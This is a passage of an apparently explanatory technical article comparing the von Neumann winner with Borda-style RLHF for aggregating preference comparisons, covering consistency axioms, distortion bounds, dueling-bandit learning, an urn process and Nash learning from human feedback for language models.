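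Collecting only one verdict per pair can also hide a real cycle. In the running example, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, three such verdicts form a cycle only 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, one option appears to beat both of the others. To tell real cycles from accidental ones, developers would need many people's verdicts on each pair.

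## What speaks for the von Neumann winner, and what speaks against it?

Von Neumann winners and Borda winners both always exist, so existence is no reason to prefer one to the other. Voting theorists usually choose between rules by testing them against principles, for example that a copy of an option shouldn't affect the result. The von Neumann winner satisfies two such principles that no other reasonable rule satisfies together, and it protects average welfare better than RLHF does. The main objections are that it can be unfair, because a bare majority can take all the weight, and that a random draw decides the outcome when there is a cycle.

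### Copies of an option

In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, and B and C share the highest Borda score. Suppose someone adds a copy of A, which ties with A and gets the same results as A against B and C. The Borda score is an average over opponents, so C's easy wins over A now count twice and C becomes the sole winner. If someone copies C instead, B's wins over C count twice and B becomes the sole winner:

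| Borda score | Original list | With a copy of A | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| **B** | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the result without changing anyone's preferences. Adding copies doesn't work this way with the von Neumann winner, which gives A, B and C weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If the list includes a copy of A, the two share A's weight of 1/3 in any proportion, and B and C keep their weights. Likewise, a copy of C only splits C's weight of 1/6.

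Copies are a practical problem for language models, which can express one answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings in the data depends on how developers sampled the responses as much as on what people prefer. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to deal with, and the von Neumann winner doesn't fully protect against them. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original.

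For example, suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so A has all the weight. Then a reworded copy of A is added, which beats A 50.1% of the time but loses to B by the same margin. The three options now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's weight jumps from zero to a third. This can only happen when A and B are almost tied. If A beats B clearly, so does any close enough copy of A, and B's weight stays at zero.

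### Adding a different option

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins by three votes to two under any of the rules discussed so far. When green is added, red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF would then favour red, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The von Neumann winner is blue in both cases.

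Its protection against such effects also has limits. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer the first of two options, so the second has no chance of winning. Adding a third option that loses to the second and beats the first, each by two votes to one, creates a cycle and raises the second option's probability from 0 to 1/3. The second option's supporters could bring this about by nominating the third option themselves.

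Brandl and colleagues state the guarantee more exactly. If we remove an option that the lottery gives no weight, the lottery is still a von Neumann winner for the remaining options. Green has no weight in the colour example, so removing it makes no difference. The third option in the other example has a weight of 1/3, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Merging two groups of judges

If two groups of judges would each choose the same lottery, it seems reasonable that they should also choose it together. Brandl and colleagues call this principle population consistency. Borda's rule satisfies it. The von Neumann winner does too, because the merged group's margins are an average of the two groups' margins, weighted by size. A lottery that at least ties with every option in both groups therefore also does so in the merged group.

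A rule that always names a single option can't satisfy this principle if it also has to choose every Condorcet winner. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved this in 1978, and the running example shows why. Suppose such a rule picks B there, and we merge those judges with a second group of the same size:

| | Running example | Second group | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
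| **A over C** | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| **B over C** | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |

B is the Condorcet winner in the second group, so the rule chooses B in both groups. But A is the Condorcet winner in the merged group, so the rule must choose A there. If the rule picks A or C in the running example, we can construct a second group that causes the same problem. The von Neumann winner avoids this because the two groups choose different lotteries, with the first choosing a mixture of all three options and the second choosing B.

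The other principle, composition consistency, concerns options that are variants of each other. For example, in a choice between two films and a hike, the films are variants if everyone ranks them next to each other. The number of films shouldn't affect the hike's chances, and the films should divide their share of the probability as they would if they were the only options.

Picking a voter at random and using that voter's favourite satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. Suppose three of six friends rank the hike first, then film 1, then film 2. One friend ranks film 1, film 2, hike, and two rank film 2, film 1, hike. Four of the six prefer film 1 to film 2, so if the films were the only options, film 1 would have a 2/3 chance. Adding the hike makes film 2 twice as likely as film 1, because the three friends who rank the hike first no longer affect the choice between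 the films. A von Neumann winner gives film 2 zero probability here.

Brandl and colleagues proved that only the von Neumann winner satisfies both principles. The theorem covers rules that meet some background conditions, such as almost always returning just one lottery. They first show that any rule satisfying the principles and these conditions must follow the majority when there are two options. They then suppose that such a rule sometimes picks a lottery that isn't a von Neumann winner. By merging the electorate where this happens with others, they construct a region of electorates in which the rule picks several options with equal probability. This region surrounds the balanced electorate, where every ranking is equally common. But they show that the rule must accept any Condorcet winner in electorates close to balance. Some electorates in the region have a Condorcet winner, so the rule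 would return two different answers there, which would happen too often for a rule that must almost always return just one.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters. It also shows how much the theorem depends on its background conditions. A rule that turned every ballot upside down and then found the von Neumann winner would satisfy both principles. The theorem excludes this rule by requiring that a lone voter choosing between two options not always get the worse one. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a limited supply of five or more, some rules satisfy both principles but sometimes accept other lotteries too.

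The theorem is a strong argument for anyone who accepts both principles. But these principles already imply that with two options, the majority's choice gets all the weight, however narrow the majority. People who think this is unfair have a reason to reject composition consistency.

### How much average welfare can a rule lose?

We can also judge a rule by how well off it leaves people on average. Comparisons are limited evidence of this because they show which option someone prefers, but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare different rules can lose as a result. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any choice could achieve to the average utility the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the highest achievable average utility.

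In this model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and users can disagree completely. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model, choosing response a over response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), where u is that user's own utility. β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, and it is the same for everyone. The bounds assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

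This noise is useful because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose 51% of users value X at 0.01 and Y at 0, while the other 49% value Y at 1 and X at 0. If everyone always chose their preferred response, X would win 51% of comparisons and take all the weight, although Y's average utility is 96 times as high. With β at 4.6, the first group chooses nearly at random while the second chooses Y 99% of the time, so Y wins about 73% of comparisons.

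Some loss is still unavoidable. Suppose 19% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, every comparison comes out almost exactly even, so no rule can tell which response is special. But its average utility is about 0.19, and that of the others is about 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that if each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

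D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The von Neumann winner achieves exactly this bound. Write U(x) for the average utility of x, which can be a response or a lottery. Gölz and colleagues show that the chance of x beating y is never more than

1/2 + β(U(x)/4 − U(y)/(4D)).

Let x be the von Neumann winner and y the response with the highest average utility. Since x wins at least half the time against y, the expression in brackets can't be negative, so U(x) is at least U(y)/D. When β is 4.6, D is about 2.34, so the von Neumann winner's average utility is at least about 43% of the best possible.

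If developers don't limit how far the model can move from the reference policy, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner's distortion is greater than D and at most D², which is about 5.5 in this case. When β is large, the distortion is about β/2 for the von Neumann winner and at least about β for RLHF.

The difference becomes much larger when developers require the model to stay close to the reference policy. If the opponent in the game has to obey the same limit, the von Neumann winner still guarantees D, measured against the best policy within the limit. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. In one example, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two responses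 in the wrong order. Because the trained model has to stay close to the reference policy, it can realistically choose only between those two.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF usually does this badly. The guarantees also depend on people's choices being noisier when they care less. As people become perfectly reliable, β and D grow without limit, and the guarantee for the von Neumann winner becomes worthless.

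### Does RLHF find the Condorcet winner anyway?

Xiao and colleagues defend RLHF by looking at how developers collect comparisons. Usually only one person judges each pair, so every recorded share is either 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it wins. If exactly one person judges every pair and some response wins all its comparisons, that response is the Condorcet winner in the data, and RLHF gives it the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, but they call it "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on labels.

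But one person's verdict on a pair may differ from the majority's, as we saw with cycles, so the Condorcet winner in the data may not be the population's. If 60% of people prefer one response to each of ten rivals, and a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair, that response wins all ten comparisons only 0.6% of the time. So the theorem doesn't show that RLHF finds the response most people prefer, and it doesn't help when the data contain a cycle at the top.

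### Doing better can reduce an option's weight

Most people would expect an option to gain, or at least not lose, when voters move it up their rankings. This principle is called monotonicity, and the von Neumann winner violates it. We saw C's weight in the running example fall from about 17% to 14% when C did better against A. If C instead improves against B, from 30% to 40%, its weight rises to 20%. So whether an improvement helps C depends on which opponent it comes against. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that the Borda winner satisfies monotonicity, as does picking a random voter's favourite. (NLHF, or Nash learning from human feedback, is a training method that aims at the von Neumann winner.)

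Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks A, B, C, a second ranks B, A, C, and a third ranks C, A, B. A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so A wins for certain. If the second voter claims to rank B, C, A, the votes form Condorcet's cycle and each option wins with probability one third.

Whether the second voter has gained depends on how they compare lotteries. The draw gives them something better than A a third of the time and something worse a third of the time, so if they compare only these probabilities, it is neither better nor worse than A. By this standard, the example is consistent with Brandl and colleagues' claim that nobody can manipulate the von Neumann winner when there is a Condorcet winner. But a voter who loves B and is almost indifferent between A and C would prefer the draw to A.

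According to *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022), voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the von Neumann winner, even when they judge lotteries by which is more likely to give them the better option. But by the same standard, voting never leaves them worse off than staying at home. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) contrasts this with the economist Hervé Moulin's theorem that any rule which always names a single option and respects Condorcet winners will sometimes penalise people for voting.

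Picking a random voter's favourite is the only rule that treats voters equally, never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, and avoids manipulation completely. Kim and colleagues measured manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They let the people who shared a favourite film misreport their rankings, and calculated how much that film's probability rose. The average gain was about 6 percentage points under RLHF and 1 point under the von Neumann winner.

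### A bare majority takes everything

If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the von Neumann winner always picks that answer, and the other 49% never get theirs. If two people in a hundred then change their minds, it always picks the other answer. Kim and colleagues object to both the unfairness and the sudden jump. The weights can also be unstable when the majorities form a cycle. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a small change in the mix of voters can noticeably alter the lottery even when every majority stays the same.

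Xiao and colleagues think that if people split 60 to 40 between two answers, a language model should produce those answers 60% and 40% of the time. With more than two answers, developers can't always match the shares of first choices, because electorates with different first choices can produce the same preference matrix. Kim and colleagues instead calculate the largest share of people who could have each option as their favourite. Anyone whose favourite is a given option prefers it to every rival, so that share can't be more than the option's lowest winning percentage. Their rule gives each option a probability in proportion to this limit.

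The difference is large in the earlier example of a hundred voters, where X beats Y by 97 votes to 3, Y beats Z by 51 to 49, and Z beats X by 52 to 48:

| | Voters who rank it first | Von Neumann winner | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 48% | 2% | 48% |
| **Y** | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| **Z** | 49% | 94% | 49% |

In this example, the proportional rule matches the first choices exactly, though it can't always do so. It also performs almost as well as the von Neumann winner, since it wins 49.1% of the time against Z, the opponent that does best against it.

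A proportional rule usually wins fewer comparisons than the von Neumann winner. Because it gives every group of supporters some share, it can't give everything to a Condorcet winner. In the film experiment, the von Neumann winner beat a randomly chosen film about 77% of the time, compared with about 60% for the strictest version of the proportional rule. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that moves gradually from proportional shares towards a single winner.

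The proportional rule also loses the protection against copies. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, the rule gives the answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. Adding a copy of the second answer makes the limits 51%, 49% and 49%, so the second answer and its copy together get 66% of the probability. This seems a serious weakness when the answers come from language models, which can easily reword the same answer.

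One argument for majority rule is that it satisfies more users when everyone's answer is drawn from the same lottery. If users split 60-40 between two answers, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of them. Giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, which is 52% of all users. But under majority rule the minority never gets its preferred answer, while proportional shares give it that answer 40% of the time.

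Developers can sometimes avoid this choice because they know something about their users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the von Neumann winner's welfare guarantee applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. Their method gives different lotteries to users from different groups, which may overlap, and they prove the same guarantee for every group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a single von Neumann winner. The method requires the developer to choose the groups in advance and know which users belong to them.

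### Is it acceptable to decide by lot?

The lottery can pick an option that most people would reject in favour of another. In the example of a hundred voters, it picks Y 4% of the time, although 97 voters prefer X. In a cycle, every option loses to some other, but some lose more heavily than others. In the running example, if B is always chosen, 60% would prefer A. The lottery picks A a third of the time, and then 80% would prefer C. On average, about 68% would prefer some particular alternative to the option drawn. The lottery protects against an opponent who has to choose before the draw, but in a public decision people can object afterwards.

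Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They reply that most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner, and then the von Neumann winner involves no chance. They cite a review of 37 studies published between 1955 and 2009, which concluded that cycles in elections can occur but are probably not widespread. The lottery also never picks an option if there is another that everyone prefers.

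Opinions differ on whether the remaining cases would be acceptable. Rivest and Shen recommended their lottery method for practical use. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover thought that nothing could be fairer, but that there was too little evidence to say whether the public would accept so much reliance on chance. They wanted the public to be consulted before anyone used the method. They also pointed out that attitudes to chance can vary between societies, since the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot.

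The objection is weaker when a group makes the same choice repeatedly. Brandl and colleagues give the examples of coworkers deciding where to have lunch and a radio station choosing songs. Over many draws, each option is used roughly in proportion to its weight. The weights can also describe shares of a budget or of time, in which case nobody has to draw lots.

A language model that answers the same question a million times is much closer to the radio station than to a presidential election. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so choosing answers by lottery is nothing new. With the weights from the running example, about 333,000 people would get A, 500,000 would get B and 167,000 would get C. But someone who asks once gets a single draw. This hardly matters for a poem, but two patients with the same symptoms could get different medical advice by chance, and a good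 balance across a million patients wouldn't help either of them.

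## How can a von Neumann winner be learned from a limited number of comparisons?

The examples so far started from a complete preference matrix, but in practice someone has to estimate it from individual judgments. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, and measuring each winning percentage to within five points takes about 385 judgments per pair, or 1.9 million in all. But we only need to find a lottery that no option beats by much, which doesn't require an accurate figure for every pair. If a learner can choose which pairs to compare, the number of judgments it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of options rather than the number of pairs.

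### Dueling bandits and regret

In the dueling bandit problem, a learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and the original problem was about a gambler who has to find the best machine while paying to play. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, traces the version with duels to Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims in 2009. They wanted to improve search engines, and earlier experiments had found that comparing two sets of results was a more reliable guide to quality than measuring how people used a single set.

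A learner has to try poor options to find out that they are poor, and regret measures the resulting loss. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) describes the standard version, which adds up the Condorcet winner's leads over the two options picked in each round. A weaker version counts only the lead over the better of the two, which makes sense if a user can ignore the worse one. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) covers both versions, but it also assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Neither version is defined for the running example, which has no Condorcet winner because A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%.

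Dudík and colleagues define regret without a Condorcet winner. Write m(c,a) for the margin of option c over option a, and let a(t) and b(t) be the two options picked in round t. After T rounds, the regret is

max over c of ½ Σ [m(c,a(t)) + m(c,b(t))],

where the sum runs over all rounds. It measures how badly the learner's choices would have lost, on average, to the best single opponent. If the learner always picks B twice in the running example, the best opponent is A, and the regret grows by 0.2 a round. If it draws both options from the von Neumann winner, every opponent has an average margin of zero or less, so any regret comes from the luck of the draw.

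When the preference matrix stays the same, dividing the regret by T gives the largest margin that any option has over the mixture of everything the learner has picked. This margin is never negative, because for every lottery there is an option that at least ties with it. It is zero only if the mixture is a von Neumann winner, so a learner with low average regret has found a good lottery. For example, an average regret of 0.1 means the mixture wins at least 45% of the time against every option.

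### Two learners that play each other

No-regret learners are algorithms for the ordinary bandit problem, in which the learner chooses one option per round and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, they earn almost as much on average as the best single option would have earned, even if an opponent chooses the rewards. Hilgendorf describes one called Exp3, which gives each option a weight and draws options at random according to their weights. When an option earns a reward, Exp3 divides the reward by the probability of drawing that option, to make up for the rounds in which it wasn't drawn. Exp3 then gives more weight to options with higher totals of these adjusted rewards.

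Nir Ailon, Zohar Karnin and Joachims suggested in 2014 that two such learners could solve the dueling problem by playing each other, an approach they called sparring. Dudík and colleagues worked out the details using Exp4.P, a relative of Exp3. In every round, each copy of the learner draws an option without seeing the other's choice. A judge then compares the options. The copy whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets −1.

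Suppose both copies start with equal weights in the running example. A loses more often than it wins, while B and C win more often than they lose, so A's weight falls. But C does well mainly because it beats A, so C wins less often as A's weight falls. B's weight then grows, and A's weight recovers because A beats B. The weights can keep cycling like this, so those from a single round may be far from the von Neumann winner, but their average over many rounds gets close to it.

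The proof is short. Let r(t) be the first copy's reward in round t, and let R be the most that either copy can fall short of the best single option, with a small allowance for luck in the judgments. For every option c, the two guarantees are:

- First copy: Σ r(t) ≥ Σ m(c,b(t)) − R
- Second copy: −Σ r(t) ≥ Σ m(c,a(t)) − R

When we add the two copies' regret bounds, the rewards cancel because one copy's gain is the other's loss. This leaves Σ [m(c,a(t)) + m(c,b(t))] ≤ 2R, so the regret is at most R.

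With probability at least 1 − δ, R is at most a constant times √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)). K is the number of options available to the learner, and |Π| is the number of fixed alternatives we compare the learner with, which for now is also K. The regret grows with the square root of T, so halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. To get the average regret down to ε, the learner needs about K ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² rounds. With ten options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,300 rounds.

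This figure leaves out constant factors, which can be large. Exp4.P's guarantee contains a factor of 12, which multiplies the number of rounds by 144. So the formula is more useful for seeing how the number of comparisons grows than for planning an experiment.

The regret bound holds even if an adversary changes the preferences in every round. In that case there is no fixed von Neumann winner to find, but it remains true that no single option would have beaten the learner's choices by much on average.

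### When the best choice depends on the situation

A search engine should give different results for different queries. Dudík and colleagues use "context" for whatever the learner knows before choosing, such as the query. In this setting, the von Neumann winner is a lottery over policies, each of which picks an action in every context. Its guarantee holds only on average over all contexts, so it can lose most comparisons on a rare kind of query. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same setting to train language models, with an added penalty.

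Sparring also works here, with each copy keeping a weight for every policy. In the bound, K is the number of actions available in each context and |Π| is the number of policies. Because the bound depends on |Π| only through its logarithm, a million policies that choose among ten actions need about 16,800 rounds in the earlier calculation, about three times as many as ten options need. The number of rounds grows this slowly because each duel gives information about every policy that would have picked one of the two actions. Earlier dueling algorithms would have had to treat each policy as a separate option, and their regret would have grown at least in proportion to the number of policies.

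But sparring has to store and update a weight for every policy, which is impossible if the policies are, for example, all decision trees of a certain size. Dudík and colleagues therefore propose two methods that never list the policies. Both need a routine that takes a set of contexts, with a loss for each action in each context, and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Ordinary classification software can serve as this routine, with contexts as examples and actions as labels. The guarantees assume that the routine finds the best policy every time, which real software may not do.

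Both methods first collect data from randomly chosen duels. Each duel covers only one of the K² ordered pairs of actions, so the learner multiplies the result by K² and records zero for every other pair. With ten actions, it records a win as 100. These records are very noisy but correct on average, so the learner can use them together to estimate any policy's margin over any other.

The learner then solves the estimated game. In the simpler method, SparringFPL, two players face each other on the recorded data. At each step, each player adds random noise to the costs, then uses the routine to find the policy that would have done best against all the opponent's earlier choices. The final lottery weights each policy by how often the first player chose it. The other method, ProjectedGD, improves one player's lottery in small steps against an opponent who always makes the most damaging reply.

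Because both methods choose pairs at random, they need about (K²/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ) exploration rounds, K times as many as sparring. With the numbers used above, that is about 168,000 rounds.

Their regret also grows faster, in proportion to T^(2/3). The learner may do badly in all m exploration rounds, and in each remaining round it uses a lottery with an error proportional to 1/√m. Longer exploration adds to the regret from the exploration rounds but reduces the regret from later ones, and the best balance is to make m proportional to T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. Dudík and colleagues point out that random exploration is nevertheless often more practical, because many large companies' systems can't adjust their choices as results come in.

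Computation is a bigger obstacle. The worst-case bound on SparringFPL's calls to the routine is about (K⁶/ε⁴) ln(|Π|/δ), and with ten actions and ε = 0.1, the first factor alone is ten billion. The theorem shows that the number of calls grows at most logarithmically with the number of policies, but not that the method is fast enough to be practical.

### Why rough estimates are good enough

These methods work because small errors in the estimated margins weaken the lottery's guarantee only slightly. Suppose every estimated margin is within ε′ of the true one. A lottery's margin over any opponent is an average of these margins, so it is also off by at most ε′. The von Neumann winner of the estimated matrix has an estimated margin of at least 0 over every opponent, so its true margin is at least −ε′. In Dudík and colleagues' lemma, the loss can be 2ε′, because their estimated margins for a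 pair don't have to be exact opposites. Any error in solving the estimated game adds to this loss.

The weights themselves can be completely wrong. Suppose three options form a weak cycle, and each estimate is off by at most two percentage points:

| | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 51% | 53% |
| **B over C** | 51% | 51% |
| **C over A** | 51% | 49% |

The true von Neumann winner chooses each option a third of the time. In the estimated matrix, A beats both B and C, so the estimated winner always chooses A. But this is almost as good as the true lottery, because A's true win rate is 51% against B and 49% against C.

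So rough estimates are enough if we only want a choice that is hard to beat. But the same errors are serious if the weights are shares of a budget, since a two-point error in a survey would leave B and C with no money.

### How many comparisons does it take?

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) study a learner that can't choose which pairs to compare. Each comparison is between two randomly chosen options. The learner fills in the matrix with the observed share of wins for each pair and finds its von Neumann winner. With d options, about d²/ε² comparisons are always enough, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is now the shortfall in the lottery's chance of winning. We would expect this, since the number of pairs grows with d² and each pair needs about 1/ε² comparisons. They prove that no method can do better in general when there are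 two or more criteria, but they don't prove this for a single criterion.

Some matrices need far fewer comparisons. The lottery's estimated result against an opponent is an average over the options it uses, so if it uses many options, their errors partly cancel. Bhatia and colleagues measure this with

σ² = max over b of Σ w(a)² P(a,b)(1 − P(a,b)),

and show that the number of comparisons needed is about σ²d²/ε². If the lottery relies on a single option, σ² can be as high as 1/4. If it spreads its weight equally over d options, each squared weight is only 1/d², and σ² is at most about 1/(4d).

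One example is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, with an odd number d of options arranged in a circle. Each option beats half of the others 75% of the time and loses to the other half 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner gives every option the same weight, so about d/ε² comparisons are enough. With 101 options, that is about a hundredth of the general figure.

This saving is probably unusual in practice. The result applies only if the von Neumann winner is unique, every option receives weight in it, and there are enough comparisons to identify the basic structure of the matrix. In the simulated elections and search data described earlier, the lottery usually gave weight to very few of the options.

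A learner that can choose which pairs to compare doesn't need such a favourable matrix. The sparring bound also grows in proportion to the number of options, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it holds for every matrix. This is possible because each copy tries options against whatever the other copy is playing, so it never has to measure contests between two weak options accurately.

A learner can do better when only a few options receive weight. The 2018 survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* describes Sparse Sparring, an algorithm that Akshay Balsubramani and others published in 2016. It drops an option once the results so far rule it out of the von Neumann winner. If the von Neumann winner is unique and uses s options, the regret is at most about √(sT) + C(P), apart from logarithmic factors. If three of 136 ranking rules receive weight, the first term is about 6.7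 times smaller than √(KT). C(P) doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it depends on the preference matrix and is probably large when many contests are close. This is the strongest of the regret bounds described here over a long enough run, but in a short run C(P) could outweigh the saving.

### An urn that finds the lottery

Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt show in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* that a group can approximate a von Neumann winner with an urn of balls and no calculation at all. Each ball carries the name of an option. In each round:

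1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option they prefer.
2. The preferred option is the group's decision for that round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both balls back.

Occasionally, with a small probability called the mutation rate, someone instead draws one ball and gives it a random label.

An option becomes more common if it beats the current mixture of balls on average, and less common if it loses. In the running example, the shares move around the cycle much as the weights did under sparring. When the shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, each option ties with the mixture, so no share tends to grow or shrink.

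Without the random labels, a label that disappeared from the urn could never return, and every ball would eventually carry the same label, even if the preferences form a cycle. If the mutation rate is too low for the size of the urn, all the balls still carry the same label for long periods. A rate that is too high pulls the shares away from the von Neumann winner and towards equality.

Brandl and Brandt prove that if the mutation rate is low enough, and the urn is large enough for that rate, the shares are close to a von Neumann winner in almost all rounds, whatever the urn contained at the start. They first consider an urn with infinitely many balls, where chance averages out and the shares follow a smooth path. Random labels make this path spiral inwards and end near the von Neumann winner, which it could otherwise circle forever. The shares in a large finite urn follow the path closely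 for a while, but eventually drift away from it by chance. The proof therefore divides time into long stretches and restarts the path from the urn's actual contents at the beginning of each. In each stretch, the path soon comes near the von Neumann winner, and the urn's shares usually stay close to the path.

The urn can work quickly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one simulation, two-thirds of 900 voters preferred the first of three options to each of the others. The urn started with 50 balls, divided almost equally among the options. By round 177 of 1,000, only 160 voters had answered a question. From that round on, at least 45 balls carried the winner's name in all but three rounds. The size of the population makes no difference, so the same run could have occurred with nine million voters.

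Brandl and Brandt used much larger simulations for preferences with a cycle. One simulation, with four options of which three shared the weight, ran for ten million rounds with 50,000 balls. They don't claim that so many are necessary, but they give no practical formula for the size of the urn when there is a cycle. Before the urn settles, the procedure can also pick an option even though every voter prefers some other one.

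The urn's main advantage is that when voters join, leave or change their minds, it moves towards the new von Neumann winner without anyone restarting it. Nobody has to rank all the options or trust an authority to count the votes. A voter who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, though one who thinks ahead might answer dishonestly to change what the urn contains later.

The relabelling is essential because without it, if the urn starts with equal numbers of each label, the options win in proportion to their Borda scores. If a majority of all voters decides each contest, instead of one voter, the urn approaches the majority version of the lottery, which ignores the size of each victory.

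Heymann adapts the urn for cases where different users should get different lotteries. Keeping a separate urn for every kind of user would be impractical, so a neural network takes a description of the user and outputs the number of balls for each option. After each comparison, training shifts the network's output towards one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser. Similar users get similar outputs, so what the network learns from one user can help with others. When the preferences form a cycle, the outputs can keep oscillating, so Heymann trains a second network to average the lotteries from the whole run.

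Heymann tested this on artificial data in which users and options were points on a plane and each user preferred the nearer option. The trained network won 50% of comparisons against von Neumann winners calculated separately for each group of users, which is about the best possible result. It won 62% to 78% against Borda winners, but Heymann doesn't make clear whether each group had its own Borda winner. If not, some of that lead may come from adapting to the user. Heymann gives no bound on how many comparisons the network needs and leaves tests on a realistic scale to future work.

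## How are language models trained towards a von Neumann winner?

As Halpern and colleagues describe, developers train a language model towards a von Neumann winner by having it compete against its own output. A linear program can't find a von Neumann winner among all the texts the model could write, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens.

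In training, a neural network replaces the lottery and another replaces the matrix. The first is the language model, called the policy, which can draw a response to a prompt and calculate the probability of any given response without storing a weight for each text. The second is a preference model. Given a prompt and two responses, it estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first, so it calculates an entry of the matrix only when training requires one. Developers can train the preference model on human comparisons or ask an existing language model which response is better.

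*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also argues for replacing the reward model because its scores depend on which responses people happened to compare. In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. Suppose annotators only compare A with B and B with C. A Bradley-Terry model can fit both results exactly, but it then predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. A preference model can learn each pair's result separately, so with enough data on a pair, it doesn't matter how often other pairs appeared. But if nobody compared A with C, its prediction for that pair is also a guess.

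### Two copies of the same task

A language model writes one token at a time, and reinforcement learning has many algorithms for such sequences of choices. These algorithms need a numerical reward, which comparisons don't directly provide. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) showed how to get such a reward from the two-player game described earlier. Both players respond to the same prompt without seeing each other's response. The player whose response is preferred gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. If neither player can do better by changing its policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

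The players can be two ordinary learning algorithms with low regret, as in sparring. Wang and colleagues show that if the judgment depends only on the final state, about S²AH³/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to get within ε of a von Neumann winner, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Text always meets this condition, because the final state contains everything the player wrote. But for text, S counts every possible beginning of a response, so the bound is far too large to be useful. Training a language model relies instead on the network generalising from the texts it has tried to those it hasn't.

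### What the penalty does to the solution

RLHF penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy μ, which is the model before preference training. Munos and colleagues add the same penalty to the game, partly because a preference model is more reliable on the kind of text it has seen. They measure the distance between a policy π and the reference by

KL(π,μ) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/μ(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Each player pays τ times its own distance, so the first player's payoff against an opponent π′ is

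P(π,π′) − τ KL(π,μ) + τ KL(π′,μ).

Without the penalty, exact ties can produce many von Neumann winners. With it, there is always exactly one equilibrium, because, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. Game theorists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies

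π(y) = μ(y) e^(P(y,π)/τ) / Z,

where P(y,π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response therefore gains weight, relative to the reference, if it does well against the model's own output. When τ is large, the solution stays close to the reference. As τ approaches zero, it approaches a von Neumann winner, provided the reference gives every response some probability. A response that the reference never produces stays at zero.

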